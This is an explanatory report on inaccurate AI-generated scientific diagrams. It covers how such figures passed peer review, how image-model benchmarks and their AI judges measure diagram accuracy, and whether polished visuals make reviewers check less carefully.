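Dai's explanation suggests that disclosing the use of Midjourney helped the images pass review. The authors had named their image model, as the rules required, and Dai took this as a sign that the images were a policy matter for someone else. But a biomedical reviewer is well placed to notice that rats don't have four testicles, whether or not Frontiers allows Midjourney.

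Better Posters, a blog about scientific graphics, argues from Dai's reply that academics treat the text as the real content of a paper and the figures as disposable. This fits what Dai said, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the other reviewer did object to the figures and because the reviewers missed serious errors in the text. One sentence in the article by Guo and colleagues lists the same four enzymes twice. Another passage describes calcineurin as a family of molecules that stick cells together. That description fits the cadherins, whereas calcineurin is an enzyme that removes phosphate groups from proteins. Hurried or superficial reading would explain how the errors in both the text and the figures passed review.

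Less is known about what went wrong at *Scientific Reports*, because the journal keeps its review reports confidential. The reviewers may not have opened the figure, or may have seen it and thought it didn't matter. Emory University's post assumes that the reviewers used AI, but gives no evidence. Marszalek attributed the failure to "human error" in the editor's handling of the paper, but didn't say what the error was. The paper went through two rounds of review, which evidently isn't enough if nobody is specifically assigned to read the figures.

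Readers caught the wrong figures in four of the six papers, namely the rat, the autism infographic and both rulers. An alert from unnamed people prompted the retraction of the DNA paper, and *PNAS* found the problem in its paper itself. Frontiers praised correction by readers in its statement, crediting "the crowdsourcing dynamic of open science". Readers caught the rat quickly because it was funny, and the same process can't be relied on to catch a dull figure with one reversed arrow.

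### Why these cases don't give an error rate

It would be useful to know what share of published AI-made diagrams are wrong. The known cases can't provide that number, because they come from a very uneven search. The relationship is

$$e = \frac{k}{n \cdot d}$$

where $e$ is the share of published AI-made diagrams that are wrong, $k$ is the number of wrong ones that have become publicly known, $n$ is the number of AI-made diagrams published, and $d$ is the share of the wrong ones that become known. Suppose a publisher has printed 1,000 AI-made diagrams and readers have exposed five. If readers find every wrong diagram, the error rate is 0.5%. If they find one in a hundred, it is 50%. Nobody knows $n$, because authors don't always declare their use of AI, and nobody knows $d$.

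The value of $d$ must also differ greatly between errors. It is probably close to one for a rat with four testicles, but it could be close to zero for an inhibition line drawn as an activation arrow. The giveaways in the cases above were misspelled words, absurd anatomy, nonexistent references and wrongly numbered rulers, which a reader can spot with almost no specialised knowledge. None of the complaints began with a biologist noticing that a clean, well-labelled pathway had an arrow the wrong way round. We can't tell from these cases whether such figures are rare or people aren't finding or reporting them.

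The calcineurin passage is a small example of this bias. Vice, Gizmodo and VentureBeat all covered the widely ridiculed rat paper at length, but none of them mentioned that its text confuses two kinds of protein. The journal has counted about 499,800 views of the article by Guo and colleagues, roughly four times as many as for the retraction notice.

The most famous cases may be the least harmful. Few people can have learned false biology from the rat figure, because it was so implausible. Curators at the Alliance of Genome Resources, which maintains databases of gene functions, discussed the paper soon after publication and noted that they hadn't used it for any annotation. It was unlikely to be used that way because it was a review article. They were more concerned about unsound papers that attract less attention, because it is hard to know when one of those has turned out to be misleading.

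Fabricated references show that public corrections can fall far short of the true number of errors. Researchers have counted these fakes systematically because a program can check a reference by looking for the cited paper in a database. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 2,810 with invented references, as 李 and 梅 report. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

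When Topaz's team published, journals had not retracted or corrected 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Someone who counted only retractions and corrections would have found about 45 of them, too few by a factor of about 60. Some of the papers were only a few months old, so the gap may shrink as journals catch up. A similar count of wrong diagrams could miss a larger or smaller share, but there is no reason to expect it to be nearly complete.

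No similar count of wrong diagrams seems to exist, and the nearest thing covers text. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analysed 500 papers that appeared to contain undeclared AI writing, mostly identified by stock chatbot phrases. Glynn thinks they are probably a small fraction of the total. The collection doesn't measure whether figures are correct, and its focus on undeclared use would exclude figures like the rat, whose authors named their image model. Glynn also found that undeclared AI seemed to appear in journals with higher citation metrics and higher fees. That might reflect how those journals work, but a widely read journal also has more readers to notice a stray chatbot phrase, so the same bias could contribute to this pattern.

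Searching retraction notices for AI-generated figures wouldn't give an accurate count of the wrong ones. The search would turn up the *PNAS* commentary, whose figure has no reported error, and miss the figure with the repeated thymine, because its notice doesn't mention AI. It would find the rat figure, but the notice doesn't include what was wrong with it. An accurate count would require checking the figures themselves.

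The mix of errors is also changing. When Bik wrote about the rat in February 2024, she warned that more realistic AI-generated figures had probably entered the literature already. A review process that lets through "dimimeriom eme" is unlikely to stop a neatly drawn mistake, so such figures could get through, but this doesn't show how many had. Subtle errors were probably less common then, when image models still garbled most labels.

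Two years later, Bik said in Dementia Researcher's *Three tips to avoid AI image mistakes in science*, a reprint of a *Nature* careers article, that "we can no longer distinguish fake from real". Someone who knows a pathway can still find a false arrow in a diagram, but only by reading it closely, and misspelled labels, the most obvious reason to do so, become rarer as image models improve. There may well be fewer scandals like the rat as a result, and this could happen even if the number of wrong diagrams stayed the same or rose. To measure the error rate, experts would have to check a random sample of published AI-made diagrams, including those that nobody has complained about.

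## How often do current models draw a correct diagram?

Error rates are easier to measure from benchmarks than from published cases, because the people who run benchmarks know how many diagrams each model drew and check all of them instead of waiting for complaints. Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of diagram. On exam-style drawing tasks, the best model tested so far gets about three in four drawings completely right. On dense figures like those in *Nature* journals, the best models supply roughly two-thirds of what the request called for, and probably very few of their drawings are free of errors.

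### Exam-style drawings

Wang and colleagues based *GenExam* on the drawing questions in exams such as A-levels and the International Baccalaureate. They collected about 40,000 images from websites and existing datasets, narrowed these to 6,500 with automatic filters, and ended up with 1,000 tasks in ten subjects, including physics, biology, music and history. For each task, GPT-5 drafted a request and a set of yes-or-no scoring points, and three PhD annotators corrected them. The average request is 75 words long and has 6.9 scoring points, though some have three and others 14.

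GPT-5 also marks each generated image, using the original as a reference. To pass the strict test, an image must get full marks on everything, though tiny flaws in spelling, logical consistency or readability don't lose marks.

Wang and colleagues filtered out images with too many components or sub-figures, partly because these were often too complex for current models to draw. The scores therefore apply to fairly simple diagrams.

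| Model | Strict score | Relaxed score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-2 | 74.6% | 93.8% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2% | 93.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 64.1% | 92.6% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 44.2% | 86.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 13.1% | 62.2% |
| FLUX.2 dev (open) | 2.4% | 42.3% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (open) | 1.5% | 35.3% |

The relaxed scores for GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 come from *DisciplineGen-1M*, by Wang and colleagues. The rows for Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 weight each subject equally, while the other rows weight each task equally. This difference can change a score by two or three points. For example, Nano Banana Pro's score rises from 70.2% to 72.7% when subjects are weighted equally. It got 40 of the 41 history drawings right, and history then counts as much as biology, which has almost four times as many tasks.

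OpenAI's models went from 13% to 75% on the strict score in two generations, so any figure for "AI models" in general goes out of date quickly. The scores in this section don't cover the newer model OpenAI announced in September in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

The relaxed scores can make models look more reliable than they are. Seedream 5.0 scored 86%, but more than half of its drawings had at least one fault. The open models, which anyone can download and run, almost never produced a flawless drawing. In *DisciplineGen-1M*, Wang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen-Image, an open model, on a large collection of academic images and added a language model to plan each picture. This raised its relaxed score from 35.8% to 51.4%, still well below the score of GPT-Image-1, which itself got only one drawing in eight completely right.

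Even a strong model's accuracy depends heavily on the type of picture. Nano Banana Pro got 86% of maps and 83% of plots and charts fully right, but only 72% of diagrams, 64% of trees and graphs, and 51% of chemical structures. It did worst on pictures in which many small parts have to connect in exactly one way. The amount of specialised knowledge a task needed mattered less, with the model's strict score falling only from 73% on tasks rated easy to 67% on those rated hard.

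The best model also varies by subject. GPT-Image-2 got 89% of biology drawings fully right, compared with 76% for Nano Banana Pro, but Nano Banana Pro did better in mathematics, by 56% to 50%. For a pathway diagram, the biology scores are a more useful guide than the overall ones.

Editing an existing picture seems to be harder than drawing a new one. On GRADE, a test of editing academic images, Wang and colleagues report relaxed scores of 87.5% for GPT-Image-2 and 82.9% for Nano Banana Pro, both lower than the same models' scores on *GenExam*. The tasks differ, so the gap may partly be due to harder questions on GRADE, but it is consistent with the unrequested changes models make when they redraw a correct figure.

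### Anatomy

*GenExam* gives only relaxed scores for biological structure and morphology, its closest category to anatomy. Nano Banana Pro got 94.7%, GPT-Image-1.5 got 92.5% and GPT-Image-1 got 76.5%. All three did worse on circuits and electronics, with 90.2%, 73.2% and 55.1% respectively. One likely reason is that a single misplaced wire changes the circuit, whereas a heart drawn slightly the wrong shape is still recognisable.

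GPT-5 gave these marks, not anatomists, and most of each mark depends on the scoring points. A list of seven questions can cover whether the left ventricle is labelled correctly and whether the aorta leaves from it. It probably won't cover an extra vessel behind the heart, because the question writers had no reason to expect one. Such an error might lower the marks for logical consistency and readability, but they count for only a fifth of the relaxed score.

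None of the benchmarks in this section gives an error rate that a medical publisher could rely on. To measure one, anatomists would need to check whole drawings, including the structures that nobody asked about. The scores do suggest that current models are much better at anatomy than those of early 2025, and that a drawing as bad as the Midjourney rat would now be unusual. But they don't show how often an otherwise convincing drawing of an organ has a vessel in the wrong place.

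### From single points to whole drawings

How can a model score 93% by one measure and 70% by another on the same drawings? Most of the gap comes from multiplication. If a model gets each scoring point right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all $n$ points right is

$$P(\text{flawless}) = p^n$$

At 95% accuracy per point, the chance of getting all 6.9 points right is $0.95^{6.9}$, or about 70%. It falls to 41% at 88% accuracy per point and rises to 93% at 99%. The last few percentage points of accuracy therefore matter a lot even for simple diagrams, and more so for the 67-item biology figures described earlier.

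The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but they aren't, as the chemistry results show most clearly. Nano Banana Pro earned 86% of the available marks on chemistry scoring points. If it had an 86% chance of getting each of 6.9 points right, about 35% of its drawings would be flawless, but 60% were. For GPT-Image-1.5, which earned 75% of the marks, the same calculation gives 14%, but 39% were flawless. The mistakes must cluster in certain drawings, presumably because a model either draws a particular molecule correctly or gets it badly wrong and loses several points at once. In biology, where Nano Banana Pro earned 96% of the marks, the calculation gives 75% and the strict score was 76%.

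If a model is 95% accurate, clustering can raise its strict score to at most 95%. Such a model makes an average of $0.05 \times 6.9 = 0.345$ mistakes per drawing. If no drawing had more than one mistake, 34.5% of drawings would be faulty and 65.5% would be flawless. If every mistake fell in a drawing that got everything wrong, 5% would be faulty and 95% would be flawless. The 70% estimate, which assumes that mistakes are independent, is close to the low end of that range.

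The formula also leaves out several features of the test. Scoring points carry different weights, so a share of marks isn't quite a share of points. Tasks with three points are easier to pass than tasks with 14. A drawing can earn every point and still fail because of its spelling, logic or readability, which lowers the strict score. So the formula explains why the two scores are far apart, but it can't reliably predict a particular model's strict score.

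### Dense figures from journals

The figures in *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* are much closer to what researchers publish. Its benchmark, FEPBench, covers physics and materials science, geography and ecology, and biology and medicine, and more than half of its 1,300 figures have several panels. Experts with PhDs wrote a request for each figure, worded as a user might describe it. An AI model and a text-recognition program then listed the items in each original figure, and human experts corrected the lists.

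The benchmark has three measures. Suppose the request is for the JAK-STAT pathway with SOCS, and the original figure also shows STAT switching on the SOCS genes.

- **Instruction faithfulness** is the share of the requested content that appears correctly, such as the line from SOCS to JAK.
- **Reasoning enrichment** is the share of the original's extra content that the model added without being asked, such as the link from STAT to the SOCS genes.
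- **Semantic precision** is the share of the drawn items that match something in either the request or the original.

All three run from 0 to 1. The tests took place in April 2026, and each model had one attempt per request, with no editing.

| | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested objects | 0.809 | 0.772 |
| Requested text | 0.389 | 0.333 |
| Requested relations | 0.573 | 0.541 |
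| Requested layout | 0.886 | 0.870 |
| Instruction faithfulness (average of the above) | 0.664 | 0.629 |
| Reasoning enrichment | 0.334 | 0.281 |
| Semantic precision | 0.703 | 0.733 |

Both models usually drew the right objects in the right arrangement but did much worse on the connections between them. On average, GPT-Image-2 got at most 57% of the requested connections fully correct. This figure is an upper limit because the scoring also gives half marks for half-right arrows.

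*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* has no strict score for whole figures. Each figure is supposed to show about 20 to 32 relations, and models draw relations so unreliably that a flawless drawing must be rare. A single omission can also lose several marks. For example, a drawing without SOCS loses marks for the object, its label and its inhibition of JAK, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the model made a separate mistake for each missing item.

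Human raters in the *Sivia* study found a similar result for machine-learning overview figures, with about 64% of required relations correct. The papers, models and scoring rules were different, but the agreement makes it less likely that the relation score is low just because the AI judge was harsh.

Every model scored lower on faithfulness when figures were more complicated, although GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro dropped the least. Most scores also fell when a figure had several panels. Splitting a large figure into simple ones and generating them separately may give better results, but the benchmark didn't test that.

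Reformatting the request made little difference to the leading models in FEPBench. When a language model reorganised the experts' requests into structured specifications, GPT-Image-2's faithfulness rose from 0.663 to 0.666 and Nano Banana Pro's fell from 0.638 to 0.620. In *Sivia*, giving the generator a list of relations raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, but that list added information missing from the short brief, whereas the structured requests in FEPBench only reordered the same information. Adding missing information to a request seems to help, but just reorganising it probably isn't worth much effort.

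### Why the text score is so low

GPT-Image-2 scored only 0.389 on requested text, though other tests show that it can spell. It scored 99.35 out of 100 on *UltraText Bench* (2026), which tests how well models write English and Chinese text in pictures, and 84% of its valid images got the maximum on all six measures. The leading models on *GenExam* also spell almost perfectly.

The tests measure different things. The spelling mark in *GenExam* is for the text that appears in the picture. FEPBench starts from a list of the text that should appear, and scores each item as

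$$\text{score} = \text{exact} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{readable} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{attached}\right)$$

where each term is 1 if the label passes and 0 if it fails. "Exact" means that the wording matches, and "attached" means that the label belongs to the right object. Because the formula multiplies by "exact", a missing label scores zero and so does one with the wrong wording.

A drawing with only eight of 20 requested labels, all spelled and placed correctly, would get full marks for spelling in *GenExam* but 0.40 in FEPBench. The exact-match rule also gives no credit for "receptor" when the list has "cytokine receptor", though a biologist would probably accept it.

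GPT-Image-2's precision for text was also low, at 0.479, so missing labels can't be the whole explanation. About half of the text items it drew matched nothing in the request or the original. Some were presumably reworded labels, which would lower the score twice, once for the missing label and once for the unexpected one. Others must have been additions. The published scores don't separate rewordings from additions, which matters because a reworded label may be harmless, while an added one is a new claim that someone has to check.

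So 0.389 means that a user who needs particular labels in a dense figure can't count on GPT-Image-2 to include them all, and should compare the drawing with a list. It doesn't mean that the model misspells six labels in ten.

### A much higher score on similar figures

Ma and colleagues also took their test material from *Nature* and *Nature Communications*, but Nano Banana Pro scored 95% on their benchmark. The score looks strict, because a picture passes a category only if it passes every check in that category. The model's pass rates were 96% for scientific laws, 95% for the structure of objects, 97% for processes and 90% for text.

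The 95% is an average of the four pass rates. A picture that fails one category still gets credit for the other three, so the share of pictures with no errors is probably lower.

Even so, a 97% pass rate for processes is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.541 for relations in FEPBench. The gap must be partly due to the test material. Ma and colleagues split multi-panel figures into separate images, and about half of their requests included a long description of what to draw. Their checks are based on the main scientific terms in each figure, while FEPBench also counts less prominent connections, which gives a drawing more chances to miss one.

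The judge's possible bias towards Nano Banana Pro may also partly explain its 95% score. But bias can't explain everything, because OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 also did far better on this benchmark, scoring 62% compared with 13% on the strict test in *GenExam*. The test by Ma and colleagues is probably easier, or its judge more lenient, for every model. The 95% score supports the claim that Nano Banana Pro can usually draw the main idea of a scientific figure, but the lower scores on other tests are a better guide for an author who needs every arrow to be right.

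### How reliable are the AI judges?

All of these scores come from AI judges, which make mistakes too. To test GPT-5 as a judge, Wang and colleagues had five experts mark 250 drawings by GPT-Image-1 in the same way. GPT-5 was right on 88.5% of the scoring points. But a drawing must pass every point, so one mistake by the judge can fail a perfect drawing. If GPT-5 made independent mistakes at that rate, it would pass only 43% of perfect drawings with an average of 6.9 points ($0.885^{6.9}$), and Nano Banana Pro could hardly have scored 70%. GPT-5 must therefore make fewer mistakes on good drawings, or make them in clusters.

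A further check, on 500 drawings by five other models, suggests that it does make fewer. On a scale of 0 to 1, the judge's correctness score differed from the experts' by an average of 0.068 for Nano Banana Pro, compared with 0.134 for Qwen-Image-2512. But Nano Banana Pro's relaxed score was only 0.07 short of perfect, so for the best models the judge's errors are about as large as the faults it is supposed to measure.

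This makes small differences between the top models hard to interpret. GPT-Image-2 got 44 more drawings right out of 1,000 than Nano Banana Pro, which could be a real advantage or partly an effect of the marking. The difference between either of them and GPT-Image-1 is far too large for judging errors to explain. Wang and colleagues report GPT-5's agreement with the experts on single scoring points and relaxed scores, but not on the strict verdict, where one wrong answer from the judge can fail a perfect drawing or pass a faulty one.

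GPT-5 doesn't seem to have favoured OpenAI's models much, since it rated Google's Nano Banana Pro far above GPT-Image-1.5. The choice of judge still matters a lot. In the same experiment, Gemini 3 Flash was right on 86.4% of scoring points, GPT-4o on 68.5%, and two smaller or older open models on about 57%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 was slightly less accurate at its highest thinking setting than at its low one.

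*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* includes a larger check against human ratings. Three experts in the relevant field rated each of 1,080 drawings, and the main AI judge, GPT-5.4, ranked the drawings in much the same order. The rank correlations were 0.89 for faithfulness, 0.84 for enrichment and 0.88 for precision, where 1 is perfect agreement. A second judge, from the Qwen family, matched the experts' rankings nearly as closely.

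Rank correlation measures whether two judges agree on which drawings are better, not how high their marks are. If GPT-5.4 gave every drawing half the experts' mark, the correlation would still be perfect. The sample also included drawings from nine models of very different quality, and it's easier to agree that GPT-Image-2 beats a weak model than to rank two good drawings. The check therefore supports the ranking of the models more than any particular score, such as the 0.389 for text. The experts' average scores would show whether GPT-5.4 marks too high or too low, but the paper reports only how well the judges agreed.

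FEPBench's precision score also has a flaw that no judge can fix, because it comes from comparing each drawing with a single original. If a model adds a phosphatase, which also inhibits JAK-STAT signalling, to a figure whose request and original both omit it, the addition is correct and might be useful, but it lowers precision as much as an invented protein would. GPT-Image-2's precision of 0.703 means that about 30% of what it drew had no support in the request or the original. Some of that was surely false, but nobody has measured how much. A model can also raise its precision by drawing less. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro had the highest precision of the nine models, at 0.747, but supplied only about half of the requested content.

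### SciDraw-Bench

Chen tried to avoid the problem of comparing diagrams with a single original. In SciDraw-Bench, the benchmark in *Can AI Draw Science?*, each task has a list of the labels, relations, parts and drawing conventions that any correct version must have, instead of a reference figure. A receptor can therefore be on the left or the right without affecting the score. The approach is sound and close to what authors need when checking their own figures.

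Chen wrote 32 tasks but ran only eight, with two pictures per task from each of three systems. SciDraw AI, a commercial platform for scientific illustration, scored 0.91 overall, compared with 0.64 for Qwen-Image and 0.57 for Ideogram v3. Sixteen pictures per system are enough to show a large difference between systems, but too few to judge any one type of figure reliably.

The comparison was also uneven. SciDraw AI can run on different image models, and Chen doesn't name the one used for these pictures. The platform also adds its own instructions to each request. Its lead could come from its scientific features or from a stronger image model. Chen didn't test it against Nano Banana Pro or GPT-Image-2, and concedes that strong commercial models can match it on several types of figure.

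The benchmark shares its name with the system that won. Chen's paper doesn't declare any connection to SciDraw AI, and the shared name doesn't prove one, but it's a good reason to want someone else to repeat the test. Anyone repeating it has to ask Chen for the task lists and the scoring program, which aren't public.

GPT-4o and a version of Gemini did most of the judging, and Chen hadn't yet compared their marks with human ones. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o got only 68.5% of scoring points right. SciDraw AI received 0.98 on all three measures that these judges marked, and Chen suspects the scale is too lenient to separate good systems.

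SciDraw-Bench's label score is too lenient, the opposite weakness to FEPBench's exact-match rule. It accepts a label if fewer than about 30% of its characters are wrong, which sensibly forgives "Cytokin" for "Cytokine". But "SOCS5" differs from "SOCS1" in only one character out of five, or 20%, so it would count as a match, as would "JAK1" for "JAK2". A drawing that named the wrong protein would therefore receive only a small deduction for the wrong character.

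## Does a polished look make reviewers check less?

Current image models still get many connections wrong in dense figures, and at journals much of the job of catching these mistakes falls to peer reviewers. A polished figure may plausibly make reviewers check less carefully, as many people worry, but the experiments cited for this mostly measured belief or trust rather than how carefully people checked. Two of the best-known results also shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments. Reviewers miss most of the serious errors that researchers plant in manuscripts, so a wrong diagram could easily pass review even if it didn't look polished.

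The claim that matters directly for peer review is that polish makes people check less. Discussions of polish tend to mix it with two other claims, that a picture makes the statement beside it seem truer and that a good-looking picture makes its maker seem more trustworthy. The claim about checking doesn't follow from these two, because a reviewer can admire a pathway diagram, think well of its authors and still compare every arrow with the text. An experimenter could test it by giving reviewers a wrong diagram in a plain version and a polished version, and counting the errors they find in each.

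The experimenter would have to count the correct arrows too. Psychologists describe this kind of judgment with two numbers:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of correct arrows that a reader accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong arrows they accept, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A high $d'$ means the reader is good at telling right from wrong, and a low $c$ means the reader is quick to say "correct". Suppose a reader accepts 90% of the correct arrows in a plain diagram and 30% of the wrong ones. Their $d'$ is 1.8. If polish only makes them more lenient, the shares might rise to 95% and 44%, and $d'$ stays the same. If polish makes them look less closely, the shares might be 90% and 50%, and $d'$ falls to 1.3. More wrong arrows get through in both cases. Telling a lenient reader to be stricter might be enough,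 but a reader who isn't looking closely has to check the figure again.

### Pictures and belief

Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed students the names of celebrities, many of them obscure. Some students had to decide within about three seconds whether the claim "This famous person is alive" was true, and others judged "This famous person is dead". Half of the names came with a photograph of the person at work. The photographs made students in both groups more likely to accept the claim, so they weren't simply treating a picture of a living person as evidence of life.

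| Participants | What they judged | Effect of the added information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92 students in New Zealand | Celebrity names, with or without a photo | 0.05 |
| 48 students in Canada | The same task with new names | 0.19 |
| 54 students in Canada | Obscure names, with a photo, a description or neither | 0.17 |
| 70 students in New Zealand | Trivia claims, with or without a photo | 0.09 |

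The effects are measured in partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers explained by the added information after setting aside the other factors in the design. All four effects were statistically significant.

The experiment with descriptions is the most informative one for diagrams. Some students got a short description of John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, instead of his photo. It listed his sex, ethnicity, hair and job, plus the word "podium". Descriptions like this raised belief about as much as photographs did. A list of words has no visual polish, so attractiveness didn't cause the effect.

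The leading explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which information comes to mind. People tend to take that ease as a sign that something is familiar or true. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people tried to remember whether they had already studied a word. They were more likely to say they had studied "boat" when it ended the sentence "The stormy seas tossed the boat" than when it ended a sentence about saving money to buy one. The stormy seas made the word easy to anticipate, and people mistook that ease for a memory. A photograph may work similarly by helping people imagine the claim. Newman and colleagues couldn't separate this explanation from others, such as people taking details in the photo as support for the claim. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) later judged that easier processing of the meaning had the most empirical support.

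A drawing of SOCS next to JAK could likewise make the false sentence "SOCS activates JAK" feel more natural, because someone who doesn't know the pathway can now picture the two proteins meeting. A biologist who knows that SOCS inhibits JAK should notice that something is wrong. The experiments offer some support for this difference. The effect was clear for obscure names and difficult trivia but not statistically significant for familiar names and easy trivia. However, the gap between familiar and obscure names was itself significant in only one of the two experiments that tested it.

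The photo effect has held up better than the other findings in this area. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, by Newman, Garry and colleagues, reports several replications, though the size of the effect depends on the setting in which people judge the claims. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that the effect also outlasts the few seconds of the original task. But all these experiments compare claims that have a picture with claims that have none, not attractive pictures with plain ones, so on this evidence a rough pencil sketch of the pathway might raise belief as much as a glossy rendering. Reviewers also have much longer to judge a diagram than the three seconds of the original task.

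An experiment with AI-made images is slightly more relevant. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, people were more likely to believe false headlines when the accompanying images were realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence. This result may not apply to diagrams, because a realistic picture of a flooded street looks like proof of a flood, while a drawing of a pathway doesn't look like proof that the pathway is correct. The experiment also found preliminary evidence that paying attention to the properties of the images lowered belief in false headlines. If that applies to diagrams, getting reviewers to examine the figure might offset some of the effect of its polished look.

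### Brain images and trivial graphs

The most famous experiments on scientific pictures are in McCabe and Castel's *Seeing is believing* (2008). They gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain-imaging studies, each with a mistake in its reasoning. One article claimed that watching television improves mathematical skill because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with only text, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. Ratings were highest with the brain image. Bar graphs did not raise the ratings for reasoning, but they did make the articles seem better written.

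This experiment is unusually relevant to checking because the articles contained real flaws. But McCabe and Castel asked students to rate the articles, not to find the flaws, so a student who noticed the unjustified inference from shared brain activity to better mathematics could still have rated the article generously.

In a second experiment, 128 students gave slightly higher ratings to articles with a brain image than to articles with an equally colourful map of brain activity. The difference (t = 1.85) passes the usual threshold for significance only on a one-sided test. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect criminals, and those who saw a brain image with it agreed more with its conclusion. McCabe and Castel described all three effects as small to medium, at 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations.

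Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on the third experiment but had trouble reproducing it. They ran it ten times, with 1,971 people in total, and combined their results with the original data. The brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment. The paper also cites mock-jury research in which brain images had little or no independent influence on verdicts.

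Michael and colleagues repeated only the BBC experiment, not the one that used articles with flawed reasoning. There, each student saw articles with and without a brain image, which may encourage people to notice that one version is easier to take in than the other. In the BBC experiment, each student saw only one version. Reviewers are in a similar position, since they get a figure with no plain copy beside it. The smaller estimate is therefore probably the better guide to peer review.

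A brain image hardly affects belief, even though a photograph of a celebrity does. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is because a brain scan means little to people who don't know where the frontal lobes are, so it can't help them imagine the claim. If they are right, a pathway diagram may most easily sway readers who know what receptors and enzymes are but don't know that particular pathway. A reviewer from a neighbouring field could well be one of them. None of these experiments tested this, and the participants were mainly students and online volunteers.

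Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported a much larger effect for graphs. According to a Cornell press release on Newswise, 96.6% of people believed that a medicine worked when its description came with a graph that added no information, compared with 67.7% of those who saw no graph. Science 2.0's *Do you believe in science?* reports 61 participants in one of their medication studies. If the percentages come from that study, the difference amounts to about nine people. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen tried to replicate the work in 2018 and couldn't, according to FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

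### Attractive charts and their makers

Chujun Lin and Mark Thornton tested whether a graph's beauty affects trust, using 310 graphs from scientific publications, 110 from news outlets and 439 from social media. According to a summary in Notes on Persuasion, *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*, people trusted a graph more if they found it beautiful, and presenting the same data more beautifully increased trust. The more beautiful versions also made people think the graph's creator was more competent. Once Lin and Thornton accounted for that impression, beauty had no significant remaining effect on trust.

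Reviewers used to have fairly good reason to infer competence from a tidy technical diagram, because drawing one took time and skill, and an author who lined up every arrow had probably also thought about where it went. Image models weaken that link, since a chatbot can now produce a neat figure in a minute. In the editing test by Sun and colleagues, the model that scored highest for looks was far from the most accurate.

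In scientific journals, papers with beautiful graphs also tended to be cited more. The graphs' beauty may not be the reason, since a well-funded laboratory might produce both better research and better graphics.

Later work suggests that beauty has a more modest effect on trust. For *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025), Morgenstern, Fox and colleagues asked 318 people for their impressions of charts in an imagined social-media feed. Beauty alone explained 12% of the variation in trust, a correlation of about 0.35. In a model with more factors, people's beliefs about the maker's intentions contributed 38% and beauty 13%. Beauty also mattered less when people thought the maker wanted to inform rather than persuade them. Most readers probably assume that a diagram in a research paper is meant to inform, so its looks may matter less than those of a chart in an advertisement.

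Polish can even reduce trust. In earlier interviews by the same team, some people assumed certain graphs were advertising because they were so well designed, and trusted uglier ones more because those seemed to come from scientists.

The participants in this survey couldn't check the charts because Morgenstern and colleagues had replaced all the text with placeholders. The results therefore describe first impressions, which might change once readers have labels and a caption to compare. There is some evidence that readers judge a chart's design separately from its content. In *A Four-Stage Framework of Visual Complexity and Trust as Mediated by Effort*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that trust in a chart's design went up and down as the chart became more complex, while trust in its data stayed stable.

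In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) report a crowdsourced study in which people shown accurate but superfluous visualizations became more supportive of heavily discriminatory predictive models. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite good reasons to question it. The study is also closer to peer review than a beauty rating is, because the models had a serious fault that people could have objected to. Still, it tested whether extra charts affect support for a model, not whether a polished drawing hides a wrong arrow, and someone can notice a fault and still support the model.

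### How many errors reviewers find anyway

Reviewers already miss many errors, and any effect of polish would come on top of that. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers added nine major and five minor errors to three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, as *Keep calm and carry on* reports. In two studies from 1998, one led by William Baxt and the other by Fiona Godlee, reviewers also missed most of the errors planted in manuscripts.

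The papers in the *BMJ* trial reported randomised controlled trials, and the planted errors seem to have been flaws in the methods and reporting rather than in drawings. The results therefore don't give a detection rate for wrong diagrams. They do show how much can slip past reviewers when looks have nothing to do with it. If each reviewer has a chance $p$ of finding an error, and $k$ reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

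$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^k$$

The *BMJ* reviewers found 29% to 33% of the major errors. At those rates, two reviewers would both miss an error 44% to 51% of the time, and three would all miss it 30% to 36% of the time.

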